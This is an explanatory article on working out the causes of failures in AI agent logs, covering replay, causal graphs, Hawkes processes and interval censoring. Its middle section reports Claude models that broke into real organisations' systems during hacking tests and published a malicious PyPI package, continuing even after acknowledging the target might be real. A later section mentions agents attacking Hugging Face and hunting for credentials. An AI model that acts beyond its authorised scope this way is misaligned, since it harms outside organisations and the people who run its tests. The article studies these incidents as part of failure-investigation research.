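Many logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, includes both for 220 failures from three agent systems. With the full record, a program that let a language model search through the run found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found the agent in 54% of cases and the step in only 17%. Removing the inputs alone caused most of this drop.

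They also re-examined the Who&When failures, whose logs contain only outputs. In at least 21% of them, they judged that a developer couldn't reliably work out the cause from the log.

A list of outputs doesn't show which messages an agent had read before it acted. The same information was missing in the case of the agent that merged a software change before it read that a test had failed. If the log includes the exact input to each step, an investigator can see whether an agent ignored the right information or never received it. Different agents usually make these two mistakes.

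Mistakes early in a run were often the hardest to find, even with full records. In runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the program found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a later step fails, which draws attention to the later step.

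### Following links instead of the list

Some programs try to avoid this by working out which steps depended on which. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CHIEF. It divides a run into subtasks, summarises what each agent saw, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that passed data to one another. A language model then describes what success would look like for each subtask. CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks that did not meet that description, setting aside errors that an agent inherited from earlier steps or that a later step corrected.

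In its developers' tests, CHIEF found 29.3% of the decisive steps in the longer Who&When runs and 52.0% in the shorter ones. A model asked to read the whole log in a single request found 5.2% and 13.5%. The graph accounts for only part of this gain. A model given the graph without the rest of the procedure found 19.0% and 24.6%, and its accuracy at naming the responsible agent on the longer runs fell from 50.0% to 37.9%.

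*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first lists suspicious steps and draws links around them. It then has a language model generate corrected versions of the run to estimate how much each correction would have helped, without rerunning the agents. Averaged over six language models, DCFA found 44.8% of the decisive steps in the shorter runs and 20.7% in the longer ones. The best alternative tested found 32.3% and 16.7%.

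These gains look smaller in a comparison by Luo and colleagues, who ran both programs under the same conditions as eight others. With two different language models, CHIEF found 29% and 32% of the steps, and DCFA found 38% and 36%. Both did much better than simply asking the model to read the log, which found 17% and 10%. But CORRECT, which reads the log as a plain list using patterns from past errors, found 41% and 45%. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival program and may not have got the best results from the others. Still, their results suggest that much of the benefit credited to graphs can also come from asking better questions about an ordinary log. DCFA did have the highest score of any program on the longer runs with one of the two models, at 31%.

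According to Duan and colleagues, AgentRx (by Barke and colleagues) looks for errors by checking constraints, and one version predicts the critical step before deciding what kind of error it was.

The links in these graphs are mostly a language model's inferences about what depended on what, so they are weaker evidence than the identifiers that some agent software records as it runs. Which links appear also depends on how the method defines a link. DCFA links one step to another only if a language model classifies the first as both necessary and sufficient for the second. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude both deletions in the example of the lost customer records, because neither was sufficient by itself.

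### Giving a language model a sorted log

DCFA also has a rule that a step can influence only steps with higher numbers. This is sensible when the numbers reflect the true order, but in a log merged from several machines, they may reflect only how the software sorted the entries.

In an earlier example, the storage log recorded only the minute, so sorting put a storage access at 17:06:00, ahead of the credential theft at 17:06:05 that made it possible. If an investigator numbers the sorted entries and gives them to DCFA, the program can only link the two events in the wrong direction, with the access as a cause of the theft. It will rule out the true cause before the language model considers any other evidence.

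A model without such a rule could make the same mistake if it is given two times five seconds apart and isn't told how precise they are. Investigators should give the model each entry's event interval instead of a single time, and state which entries have no known order. Labels such as "server-12" and "storage-4" are also safer than numbering the merged list from 1, because the model could take the numbers as an order between the two machines that nobody has established.

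Another useful check is to give the model the same log several times with the tied entries in different orders. If it identifies whichever of the theft and the access is listed first as the cause, its answer depends on the order. A log with many ties has too many possible orders to try them all, but a random sample will usually reveal the problem. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, for example if the model misses the right evidence every time.

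### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A program that only reads a log can suggest a cause but can't test it. Investigators can test a suspected cause by replay, which means running the agent again from a chosen point, with or without a change. If they suspect that a tool result misled the agent, they can restore the transcript up to that result, edit the result, and let the agent continue.

Because agents behave partly at random, investigators need to repeat both versions. The effect of the change is

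(share of unchanged replays that fail) − (share of changed replays that fail).

If 18 of 20 unchanged replays fail and only 6 of 20 fail after the edit, the edit reduced the failure rate from 90% to 30%. A single success after the edit would have been much weaker evidence, since two unchanged replays also succeeded. The 2025 definition of a decisive error treats each run as if it had one fixed outcome. A more practical definition could be the earliest step whose correction lowers the failure rate by a large amount that investigators choose in advance.

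Replay has so far helped failure attribution programs modestly. Chen and colleagues let their program rerun agents from the steps it suspected, which raised the share of decisive steps it found from 30.3% to 33.3%. The share of responsible agents it found hardly changed, rising from 65.9% to 66.7%. The team mostly replayed single steps, so longer replays might help more.

FAMAS, a program by Ge and colleagues, reruns the whole failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. In the comparison by Wang, Wu and colleagues, it found 41.4% of the decisive steps in the longer Who&When runs, well ahead of CHIEF, but only 23.8% in the shorter runs, less than half of CHIEF's score. It used about 432,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) for each of the longer failures, while CHIEF used 55,000. AgenTracer uses replays to train a small model, which can then analyze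 new failures without rerunning them. It found 20.7% of the steps in the longer runs and 42.9% in the shorter ones.

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are themselves opinions about what would have happened. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their program identifies makes the agents succeed when rerun.

### How replay changed Anthropic's explanation

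In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that the models had mostly taken the real systems for part of the simulation. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models' written reasoning supported this view, since the models often called the internet a simulation in it.

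Anthropic dropped this explanation two months later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly kept pursuing their tasks. The company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Replays were an important part of the new evidence.

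The most detailed tests concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. If the model went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to publish the package.

To test this, Anthropic restarted the run from action 58, when the model was still exploring and had done nothing harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package plan. Researchers edited the information just before each point to make the internet look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns. Another language model judged what the first model did.

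At action 67, evidence that the internet was real increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the evidence. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and proceeded anyway.

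Two stronger changes did affect its behaviour. In one, researchers added a line to a tool result stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. In the other, they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read this reminder immediately before acting, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came between the reminder and the action, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, it never stopped.

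The July explanation was therefore partly right. Mythos 5 held back when it had no room for doubt, so its belief about the internet made some difference. But the explanation can't account for the replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real and continued at the same rate.

To find out when the model became confident, Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the package plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. This suggests that much of the model's certainty came after the decision it was supposed to explain. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the answers depended heavily on how and when researchers asked. When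 they asked a similar question after replaying the run from actions 58 and 67, just before the model committed to the plan, the model acknowledged possible real effects only 10% of the time with unedited evidence.

In another test, researchers showed each tool result from the run, without any context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results. The model could recognise the evidence in isolation, but during the run it clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1% of its actions.

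Replays also changed the interpretation of the one model that had stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, an internal research model, ended its attack once it identified its target as a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when researchers restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never did when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Identifying the company as real probably caused the model to stop in the original run, but the same evidence wasn't enough in most replays.

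Even at a rate of 5.5%, the model might have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depended strongly on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The misconfiguration is a cause under either explanation, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It could count as the earliest decisive error, but a program that chooses among the steps in the models' transcripts couldn't select it, because it happened before the models' first action and isn't recorded as a step.

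### Where replay falls short

Rare behaviour takes many replays to study because outcomes vary randomly. If a model stops in 5.5% of replays, investigators need 53 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it stop at least once, and far more to measure whether an edit changes the rate. Someone who ran only ten replays of the research model would more likely than not have seen no stops, and might have concluded that stopping was impossible.

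A replay also needs a starting state, which investigators may not know if timestamps are tied. To rerun agent A from just before it deleted the backup, they have to decide whether B had already deleted the live database. They can try both, but if the records are lost each time, the replays confirm that either order could have led to the failure without showing which one did. Agents running in parallel may also finish their steps in a different order on each run, so a failure that depended on timing may not happen again.

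Replays can't restore much of the outside world. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and researchers couldn't reasonably ask the affected companies to let Claude attack them again. For replays longer than a single turn, Anthropic had another Claude model invent the results of tool calls. These invented results may add hints or omit ones that the real results contained. The replays also kept the earlier part of each transcript, so a model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing what it had already started. Anthropic trusts its replays less than the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

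Investigators may also lack the right model, because developers withdraw old models and outsiders often can't use internal ones. Running a newer model instead tests a different agent. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access only to the newer models could easily have underestimated how likely the original behaviour was.

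Even a perfect replay shows only what can cause or prevent a failure, not always what did cause it. The scope reminder stopped Mythos 5 in most replays, but disconnecting the computer would also have stopped it, and we wouldn't call leaving it connected the cause of the attack. Replay is also little help with preemption. If two stolen tokens could each open a storage area, an agent will get in with either one in a replay, so investigators need the original log to find out which it used.

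## Learning cause and effect from many logs with coarse timestamps

Developers with logs from hundreds of agent runs can look for the cause of one failure, but also for general patterns, such as whether failed logins tend to make agents search for other people's credentials. Standard methods for learning such links rely on causes appearing before their effects. Coarse timestamps put many causes in the same recording period as their effects, so these methods can miss real links or report them backwards.

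### Prediction as evidence of cause

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a way to look for causes in measurements taken over time. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if X's past values improve predictions of Y that already use Y's own past and everything else in the data.

Suppose an analyst counts failed logins (X) and credential searches (Y) in each minute. Granger's original test compares two models, as Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, explain. With two minutes of history, the models are

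Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + error  
Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + error

If adding the failed logins improves the predictions by more than chance would explain, failed logins Granger-cause searches.

This doesn't prove that preventing failed logins would reduce searches. If a server goes down, logins may fail immediately, and agents may start searching a few minutes later because their files have also disappeared. Failed logins then predict searches without causing them, and the test will show a link unless the data include the outage.

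Logs record separate events at irregular times, so analysts often use a Hawkes process instead. This is a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. Wu, Idé and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes*, give the standard version for several types of event. In slightly different notation, the rate of type-B events at time t, called the intensity, is

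λ(B, t) = μ(B) + Σ α(vᵢ, B) φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ(B) is the rate at which B happens without any trigger. The sum covers every earlier event i, which has type vᵢ and happened at time tᵢ. The weight α is how strongly that type of event triggers B, and φ describes how the effect fades. If φ is scaled so that its total over time is one, α is the average number of B events that each event of that type directly triggers. With a weight of 0.5 from failed logins to searches, ten failed logins would directly trigger five searches on average.

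If the weight from A to B is zero, past A events don't change the rate of B, so A doesn't Granger-cause B. An analyst can therefore estimate the weights to learn which types of event are linked. These weights describe types of event rather than particular logins and searches. Wu and colleagues built a model that gives each pair of individual events its own weight, but it too counts only events with an earlier timestamp as possible causes.

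### A two-second delay in one-minute data

Suppose every failed login triggers a search two seconds later, and the log gives times only to the minute. About 97% of the searches (1 − 2/60, by the formula for shared timestamps) fall in the same minute as the login that triggered them. A method that uses only events from earlier minutes can link only the other 3% to their logins. It would estimate a weight of about 0.03 instead of the true weight of 1, and would probably discard the link as noise.

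Clock error can make this worse. If the clock that times the searches is five seconds behind, each search appears to happen three seconds before its login. About 95% of the pairs get the same minute timestamp, but in the other 5% the search always falls in the earlier minute, so searches will appear to cause failed logins.

In *Prior-Driven Multi-Scale Causal Discovery in Topological Event Sequences for Anomaly Tracing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of coarse recording. Their program, PMCDTrace, uses a Hawkes process to find links between types of alarm in phone networks, and counts only strictly earlier events as causes. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported links that are right with the share of true links found. As they widened the recording interval, PMCDTrace's score fell from 0.91 to 0.33, and the other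 programs they tested also did worse.

An analyst can instead use failed logins in a given minute to help predict searches in the same minute. Researchers call this an instantaneous effect, although the effect usually happened too quickly for the data to show the delay. Butler and colleagues say such effects are often a sign that measurements were too infrequent. Including them recovers the missing connection but not its direction. If this minute's failed logins help predict this minute's searches, the searches also help predict the failed logins, so the analyst needs some other reason to decide which came first.

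### When the data skip moments

Coarse data can come from subsampling or aggregation. Subsampling keeps occasional readings and loses everything in between, as when a monitoring system checks a server's memory once a minute. Aggregation adds up or averages everything in a period. Counting log entries by the minute is aggregation, because the log still includes every event and loses only the order within each minute.

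Subsampling can make causal links appear reversed. Suppose three agents pass tasks around a circle, and each takes a minute. If A is busy, B will be busy a minute later, then C, then A again. If a monitoring system records how busy they are only every second minute, A's activity at one reading predicts C's at the next, because the effect passed through B between readings. Similarly, C's predicts B's and B's predicts A's, so the tasks appear to go around the circle in the wrong direction.

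Subsampling can also create false direct links. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, give an example with three variables, in which the first affects the third only through the second. When every other time step is missing, the first appears to act on the third directly. Someone trying to control the third variable might then try to change both the first and the second, when changing the second would be enough.

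Hyttinen and colleagues wrote a program that takes the links in the subsampled data and finds all the fine-scale structures that could have produced them. There may be many, even if the analyst knows how many steps separate the readings. If the analyst doesn't know, the same links can have opposite explanations. When three agents pass tasks around a circle, two steps look like one step backwards and four steps look like one step forwards, so the tasks could be moving in either direction.

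The search is hard in principle, but the program handled 65 variables within an hour when few of them were linked. An earlier program handled only 35. If no structure fits exactly because of errors in the data, the newer program looks for the closest fit, giving more weight to the links the data support best.

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under further assumptions, an analyst can identify every link between variables from the data. The method relies on the trace that a missing value often leaves in the next reading. Suppose a server's request queue affects its memory use, which then affects its error rate, but the monitoring system missed the moment when memory use rose. The next memory reading still carries some information about that moment, so an analyst can use it as a stand-in for the missing value to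 test whether the queue affects errors other than through memory.

This method requires each variable to influence its own later values. Memory use and whether an agent holds a valid token both meet this requirement. But a single failed login may leave nothing to measure a minute later, so the method suits readings of a system's state better than lists of separate events. It also assumes that the causal links stay the same over time and that no important variable is missing from the data altogether.

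### When the data add up a period

Aggregation can create false links even when no event is missing. Suppose the number of messages agents send in a minute is the square of the number of active agents, and the resulting delay in milliseconds is the square of the number of messages. The agents affect the delay only through their messages. Now compare two two-minute periods:

| Active agents | Messages | Total agents | Total messages | Total delay |
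|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 4 | 9, then 16 | 7 | 25 | 337 |
| 5, then 0 | 25, then 0 | 5 | 25 | 625 |

The total number of messages is the same, but the delays are very different. An analyst who has only the totals will find that the number of agents helps predict the delay even after accounting for messages, and may conclude that agents also cause delays by some route other than messages.

Fan, Gong and Zhang (2024), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data*, found this problem after adding up just two steps. They simulated chains in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, then tested whether X and Z were still related once Y was known. When both effects were nonlinear, as in the example with the agents, the test wrongly reported a relation in 58% of runs, compared with an expected rate of about 5%. When at least one effect was linear, the error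 rate was 5%. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) reaches a stricter result for pooled measurements of gene activity, where only linear relations (with or without an added constant) are guaranteed to survive.

Even with linear effects, the direction can be lost. In 2017 Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, studied systems of the form

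xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where x is a list of measurements, e is random noise, and the table of numbers A shows how strongly each measurement affects each of the others one step later. If the data average every k steps, standard methods recover at best Aᵏ, the effects after k steps. Gong and colleagues proved that an analyst can recover A itself if k is known, the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution, and some technical conditions hold.

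The calculation becomes much harder as k grows, so when k is larger than about six, they recommend an approximation that treats all effects as instantaneous. If there are no loops between the variables, the approximation can still show which variables affect which others, but not how much each depends on its own past.

The approximation also requires noise that isn't normally distributed, and adding up many steps brings the noise closer to a normal distribution. Fan and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which X caused Y, then used a program that infers direction from non-normal noise. It was nearly always right when each observation combined only a few steps, but at about 30 steps it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A process that takes two seconds per step goes through 30 steps in a minute, so in one-minute data this approach could get the direction of about half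 the links wrong.

### Adding same-period effects to a Hawkes process

Event counts have a mathematical structure that measurements such as memory use lack, and this structure may help identify the direction of causation. But fitting a Hawkes process to counts is difficult. Five events in a minute could have happened at countless combinations of times, each implying different chances of triggering further events. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) notes that there is no usable exact formula for the probability of such interval-censored data.

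Researchers use approximations instead. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) replaces the changing rate of events with its average over all event histories possible under the model. The expected count in each period then depends only on the model's parameters, and the analyst chooses the parameters that best match the observed counts.

Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Hawkes Processes for Learning Causal Structure from Discrete-Time Event Sequences*, use a different approximation, designed to find links within a period. If X(u, i) is the number of type-u events in period i, the intensity of type v in period k is

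λ(v, k) = μ(v) + Σ φ(u, v, (k − i)Δ) X(u, i),

where the sum covers all types u and all periods i up to and including k. An ordinary model would stop at period k − 1. The terms with i = k let failed logins in this minute raise the expected number of searches in the same minute. Events of type v in period k are left out, since it would make no sense to predict a count from itself.

The model treats each count as Poisson, the distribution that results when events happen independently at a given rate. An analyst can then calculate how probable the observed counts are for any set of links. Extra links nearly always improve the fit slightly, even if they only match random noise, so Qiao and colleagues subtract a penalty for each one. Leaving out constants, the score is

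Σ [X(v, k) log λ(v, k) − λ(v, k)Δ] − penalty × number of links.

Their program starts with no links and tries every way to add, remove or reverse one. For each version it estimates the strengths again and calculates the score, rejecting any version whose links form a loop. It keeps the best version and repeats until no single change helps. A search like this can miss a better set of links that requires two changes at once.

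The score can identify the direction of causation because causes and effects vary differently. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose failed logins follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean and variance of two a minute. Each failed login triggers an average of 0.5 searches in the same minute, and other causes add an average of one search a minute. Searches then also have a mean of two, but their variance is 2.5 because variation in the number of failed logins adds to their own. If searches had been the original cause, their variance would have been two.

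Qiao and colleagues proved that for two types of event in this model, no model with the causal direction reversed gives the same distribution of counts. They extended the result to any number of types, assuming that no common cause is missing and that every causal connection leaves a statistical trace.

The proof depends heavily on untriggered events being Poisson. Agents often retry a failed action several times in a few seconds, which makes counts vary more than Poisson counts would. Suppose the failed logins still average two a minute but have a variance of six. If they trigger searches as before, the variance of the searches is 3.5. The logins now vary more than the searches, and a rough calculation suggests the score would favour searches as the cause. The model can't represent retries within a minute because it leaves out same-period effects between events of the same type.

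In simulations that followed the model's assumptions, structural Hawkes processes had higher F1 scores than every alternative tested, though they also did worse as the recording interval widened. Qiao and colleagues then tested them on eight months of alarms from a phone network with 55 devices and 18 types of alarm, where experts had identified the true links. When they rounded the times from whole seconds to intervals of up to nine seconds, their method improved while the others got worse. According to them, delays in the logging system had made the one-second times inaccurate, and wider intervals hid those errors. The improvement may not continue at one-minute intervals, which are much coarser than nine seconds.

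### Root causes in phone networks and cloud services

These methods suit phone networks, where one fault can set off hundreds of alarms on different devices. Tian and colleagues tested PMCDTrace on three sets of real alarms. The program also uses the network's physical layout, assuming that an alarm can affect only nearby devices. On the smallest set, its F1 score was 0.56, the highest of the eight programs tested. About half of the causal links it reported were right, and it missed about 40% of the true ones.

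On the two larger sets it found about 91% of the true links, but only about 26% of the links it reported were right. Its scores of 0.41 and 0.40 were again the highest, though they barely beat the 0.40 that a program would get by declaring every type of alarm a cause of every other. Two of the other programs appear to have done that on one of these sets. Tian and colleagues also chose the cut-off for reporting a link that scored best on validation data with known links, and an investigator of a new system wouldn't have such data.

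Cloud services often have even coarser data. Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023), in *The PetShop Dataset*, ran a demonstration website for adopting pets, with 41 connected components such as databases and storage systems. They introduced 68 faults and recorded the number of requests, response times and availability in five-minute windows. They then tested whether various methods could work out which component had caused the website to slow down or fail. Some of the methods had access to a map of which components called which. The following figures combine results for all 68 faults:

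| Method | Used the map | True cause among its top three |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Yes | 87% |
| CIRCA | Yes | 79% |
| Counterfactual attribution | Yes | 49% |
| Correlation | No | 78% |
| RCD | No | 37% |
| ε-Diagnosis | No | 9% |

Traversal, a simple rule that needs no timing, looks for an abnormal component whose dependencies are all normal and which is connected to the website through other abnormal components. If the website calls a search service, a slow search service will slow down the website, so problems travel in the opposite direction to calls. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) therefore reverses the arrows in the call map to get a causal map, which provides the direction that five-minute data can't.

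Correlation just ranks abnormal components by how closely they move with the website's problems. Surprisingly, it ranked the right component first more often than any other method, including those given the map. But the test was unusually easy for correlation. In the map, the website affected no other component and shared no common cause with one, which ruled out two of the main reasons correlation can point to the wrong component. RCD and ε-Diagnosis had done well in earlier tests with hundreds of measurements, such as one per second, and Hardt and colleagues point out that the two methods aren't designed for so little data.

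All the methods also returned root causes for data from periods with no fault. Investigators should therefore first establish that something went wrong, and not treat a method's output as evidence that it did.

### Would these methods work on agent logs?

Nobody appears to have tested structural Hawkes processes, or the methods for recovering links from subsampled and aggregated data, on logs from AI agents. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on event rates suit agent transcripts poorly, because errors in the transcripts are sparse and only partly ordered. Much of the related work on agents finds causal links in other ways. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, AgentTrace builds its causal graph from the order of steps, messages between agents and the data they share. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical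 Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does use an algorithm that learns causal structure over time, to find the critical step in a failed run.

EDGE comes closest to learning which types of error tend to cause which others. It starts with runs in which people have labelled several errors. For error types A and B, it calculates how often A came first in runs with both, ignoring ties, and how much more common B was in runs with A than in runs without it. If both figures are high enough, the link from A to B becomes a candidate.

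Hou and colleagues then test some of the candidates by replay. They have a language model correct error A, let the run continue from there, and check whether B still appears. The replay reuses all tool results from the original run, so the test can miss effects that pass through a tool. For example, if A was a badly worded web search, the corrected search will still return the old results.

When Hou and colleagues gave the links to language models as hints, most of the models got better at naming the types of error in a run. On one set of tasks, the F1 score of GPT-oss-120B rose from 0.26 to 0.37. But the researchers had learned the links from all the labelled runs, including the test runs, so the gain on new runs might be smaller. Better detection doesn't prove that the links are causal, because knowing that two errors often occur together would help too.

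Most of these statistical methods also assume that no common cause is missing from the data, which may not hold for agent logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on only two models and read the same message board. A single post could make some agents search for credentials and others scan servers, and an analyst without the board's contents might conclude that one activity caused the other. Butler and colleagues describe methods, such as LPCMCI, that allow for hidden causes. These methods can indicate that two variables share an unknown cause but can't identify it, and they are usually practical only with a modest number of variables.

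Structural Hawkes processes also don't allow loops within a period. Two agents can exchange several messages in a minute, each reply depending on the last, so the influence goes both ways. The model can include only one direction of influence or neither. Loops can also involve a single agent, for instance if errors lead to retries that overload a server and cause more errors. Hardt and colleagues warn of a similar loop on real websites, where people refresh a slow page and add to the traffic. Finer timestamps would help by separating the messages into different periods.

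Finally, the methods assume that the links stay the same over time. The number of events can change, but a failed login must have the same average effect on searches throughout. That is doubtful for agents that learn from one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, many more agents joined in after one of them found a way to read files from a server. Before that discovery, an agent may have given up after a failed login, whereas later it may have tried the new technique. A model fitted to the whole log would average the two effects. An analyst could fit the periods before and after separately, but would have less data for each and would need to know roughly when the change happened.

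Developers could find out how much coarse timestamps matter by using logs with precise times, such as those from the testing software Inspect. They could learn the causal links from those times, round them to the minute and run the same method again. If a link disappears or reverses, the method couldn't have found it reliably in a coarser log.

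## Estimating delays and effects when only a date or time range is known

After updating the model behind an agent, developers may want to know how long faults take to appear and whether the update made incidents more common. Their records may give only dates, or only the last time somebody saw the agent working and the first time they saw it fail. Medical statisticians have dealt with such data for decades, because a doctor may know only that a patient became infected between a negative test in March and a positive one in June. They call this interval censoring.

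### Using the probability of a range

To estimate how long faults take to appear, a statistician can model the delays with a probability curve that depends on an unknown quantity, such as the average delay. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are for each value of that quantity, and the estimate is the value that makes the likelihood largest. The likelihood uses the height of the curve when a delay is known exactly, and the probability that the delay falls within the range when only a range is known.

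If F(t) is the probability that the fault has appeared by time t, a fault that appeared after time L and no later than time R contributes

F(R) − F(L)

to the likelihood, as *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) sets out. If the fault hadn't appeared by the last check, the contribution is 1 − F(L). For independent events, the analyst multiplies the contributions together.

Suppose an agent works properly one day after an update but has failed by the next check, on day nine. If faults appear at a constant rate with an average delay of m days, the probability of a failure between the two checks is e^(−1/m) − e^(−9/m), which is largest when m is about 3.6. Assuming that the fault appeared at the midpoint, day five, would give an estimated average of five days. This is too long because a constant rate makes the first failure more likely to come early in the range than late.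 *Comparison of incubation period distribution of human infections with MERS-CoV* warns that midpoints also overestimate incubation periods, the times between infection and symptoms. Adding more events with equally wide ranges wouldn't remove the error.

The method assumes that the timing of the checks doesn't depend on when the fault appeared. If staff check an agent only after a customer complains, the fault probably appeared near the end of the range, and estimates from the likelihood above will be too early.

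### Turnbull's estimator

Faults may not appear at a constant rate. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, showed how to estimate the distribution of event times without assuming its shape. Suppose five customers use the same updated agent, and staff check each one occasionally. The times are in days since the update:

| Customer | Last check without the fault | First check with the fault |
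|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 9 |

The first step is to find the intervals that can have nonzero probability in the best estimate. Each one starts at a time in the middle column and ends at a time in the last column, with no other time from the table in between. In this example, the intervals are days 1 to 2, 3 to 4, and 6 to 8. The period from day 2 to day 3 gets no probability because it fits only customer B. Moving any probability placed there to days 1 to 2 would fit B just as well and A better.

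The estimator then starts with a guess, such as one third for each interval, and shares out each customer among the intervals that fit:

| Customer | Days 1–2 | Days 3–4 | Days 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New estimate | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Dividing each total by five gives the new estimate. In the next round, B's and D's shares are each split 30 to 40 instead of equally, which gives 28.6%, 42.9% and 28.6%. The estimates eventually settle at 27.6%, 44.7% and 27.6%.

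Turnbull proved that repeating this step leads to a maximum of the likelihood, but this can take many rounds. In his example with four observations and three intervals, the middle interval should end up with no probability, but after k rounds it still has 1/(k + 3). Under a stopping rule he suggests, which ends the process when no estimate changes by more than 0.0001, about 1% would remain there. *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives a test for whether an estimate has reached the maximum, which is safer than relying on small changes.

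The estimate doesn't show when within an interval the events happened, so the share of customers with the fault by the end of day 7 could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. It is 72% if all the probability for days 6 to 8 falls on day 8, and 100% if it all falls by the end of day 7. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) keeps both extremes and allows for the small number of observations. With n observations, it sets aside a probability of 1/(n + 1) that could fall at any time. For a sixth customer, the chance of getting past day 7 without the fault is then between 0% and 40%.

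An analyst might also want to know whether longer faults do more damage, but have only a range for each fault's duration. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) extends the method to regressions with this kind of predictor.

### Delays with two uncertain ends

If a company released a model on Monday and an incident happened on Wednesday, the delay was between one and three days. It was close to one day if the release came at the end of Monday and the incident at the start of Wednesday, and close to three if the release came at the start of Monday and the incident at the end of Wednesday. A delay like this is doubly interval-censored, because its start and end are each known only to the day.

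Epidemiologists have the most experience with such delays, because they often know only the dates of infection and first symptoms. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise treating both events as censored even if each has a single date. The likelihood has to consider every possible pair of times. For a release between E₁ and E₂ and an incident between S₁ and S₂, it is

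∫ ∫ g(e) f(s − e) ds de,

where e runs from E₁ to E₂ and s from S₁ to S₂. The function g gives the probability of each release time, and f gives the probability of each delay. *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* used this formula early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with every exposure time in the range equally likely.

Rounding timestamps to dates can leave the average delay correct but make delays look more variable than they are. If updates are spread evenly over the day and a fault always appears six hours after an update, the two have the same date three times in four. Otherwise, the fault has the next day's date. The average difference between the dates is a quarter of a day, which is correct, but the standard deviation is about ten hours, even though the true delays don't vary.

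Treating only one end of the delay as uncertain can make the average wrong too. If an analyst assumes that every update happened at midnight at the start of its date, but that the fault could have appeared at any time on its date, the estimated average delay will be half a day too long.

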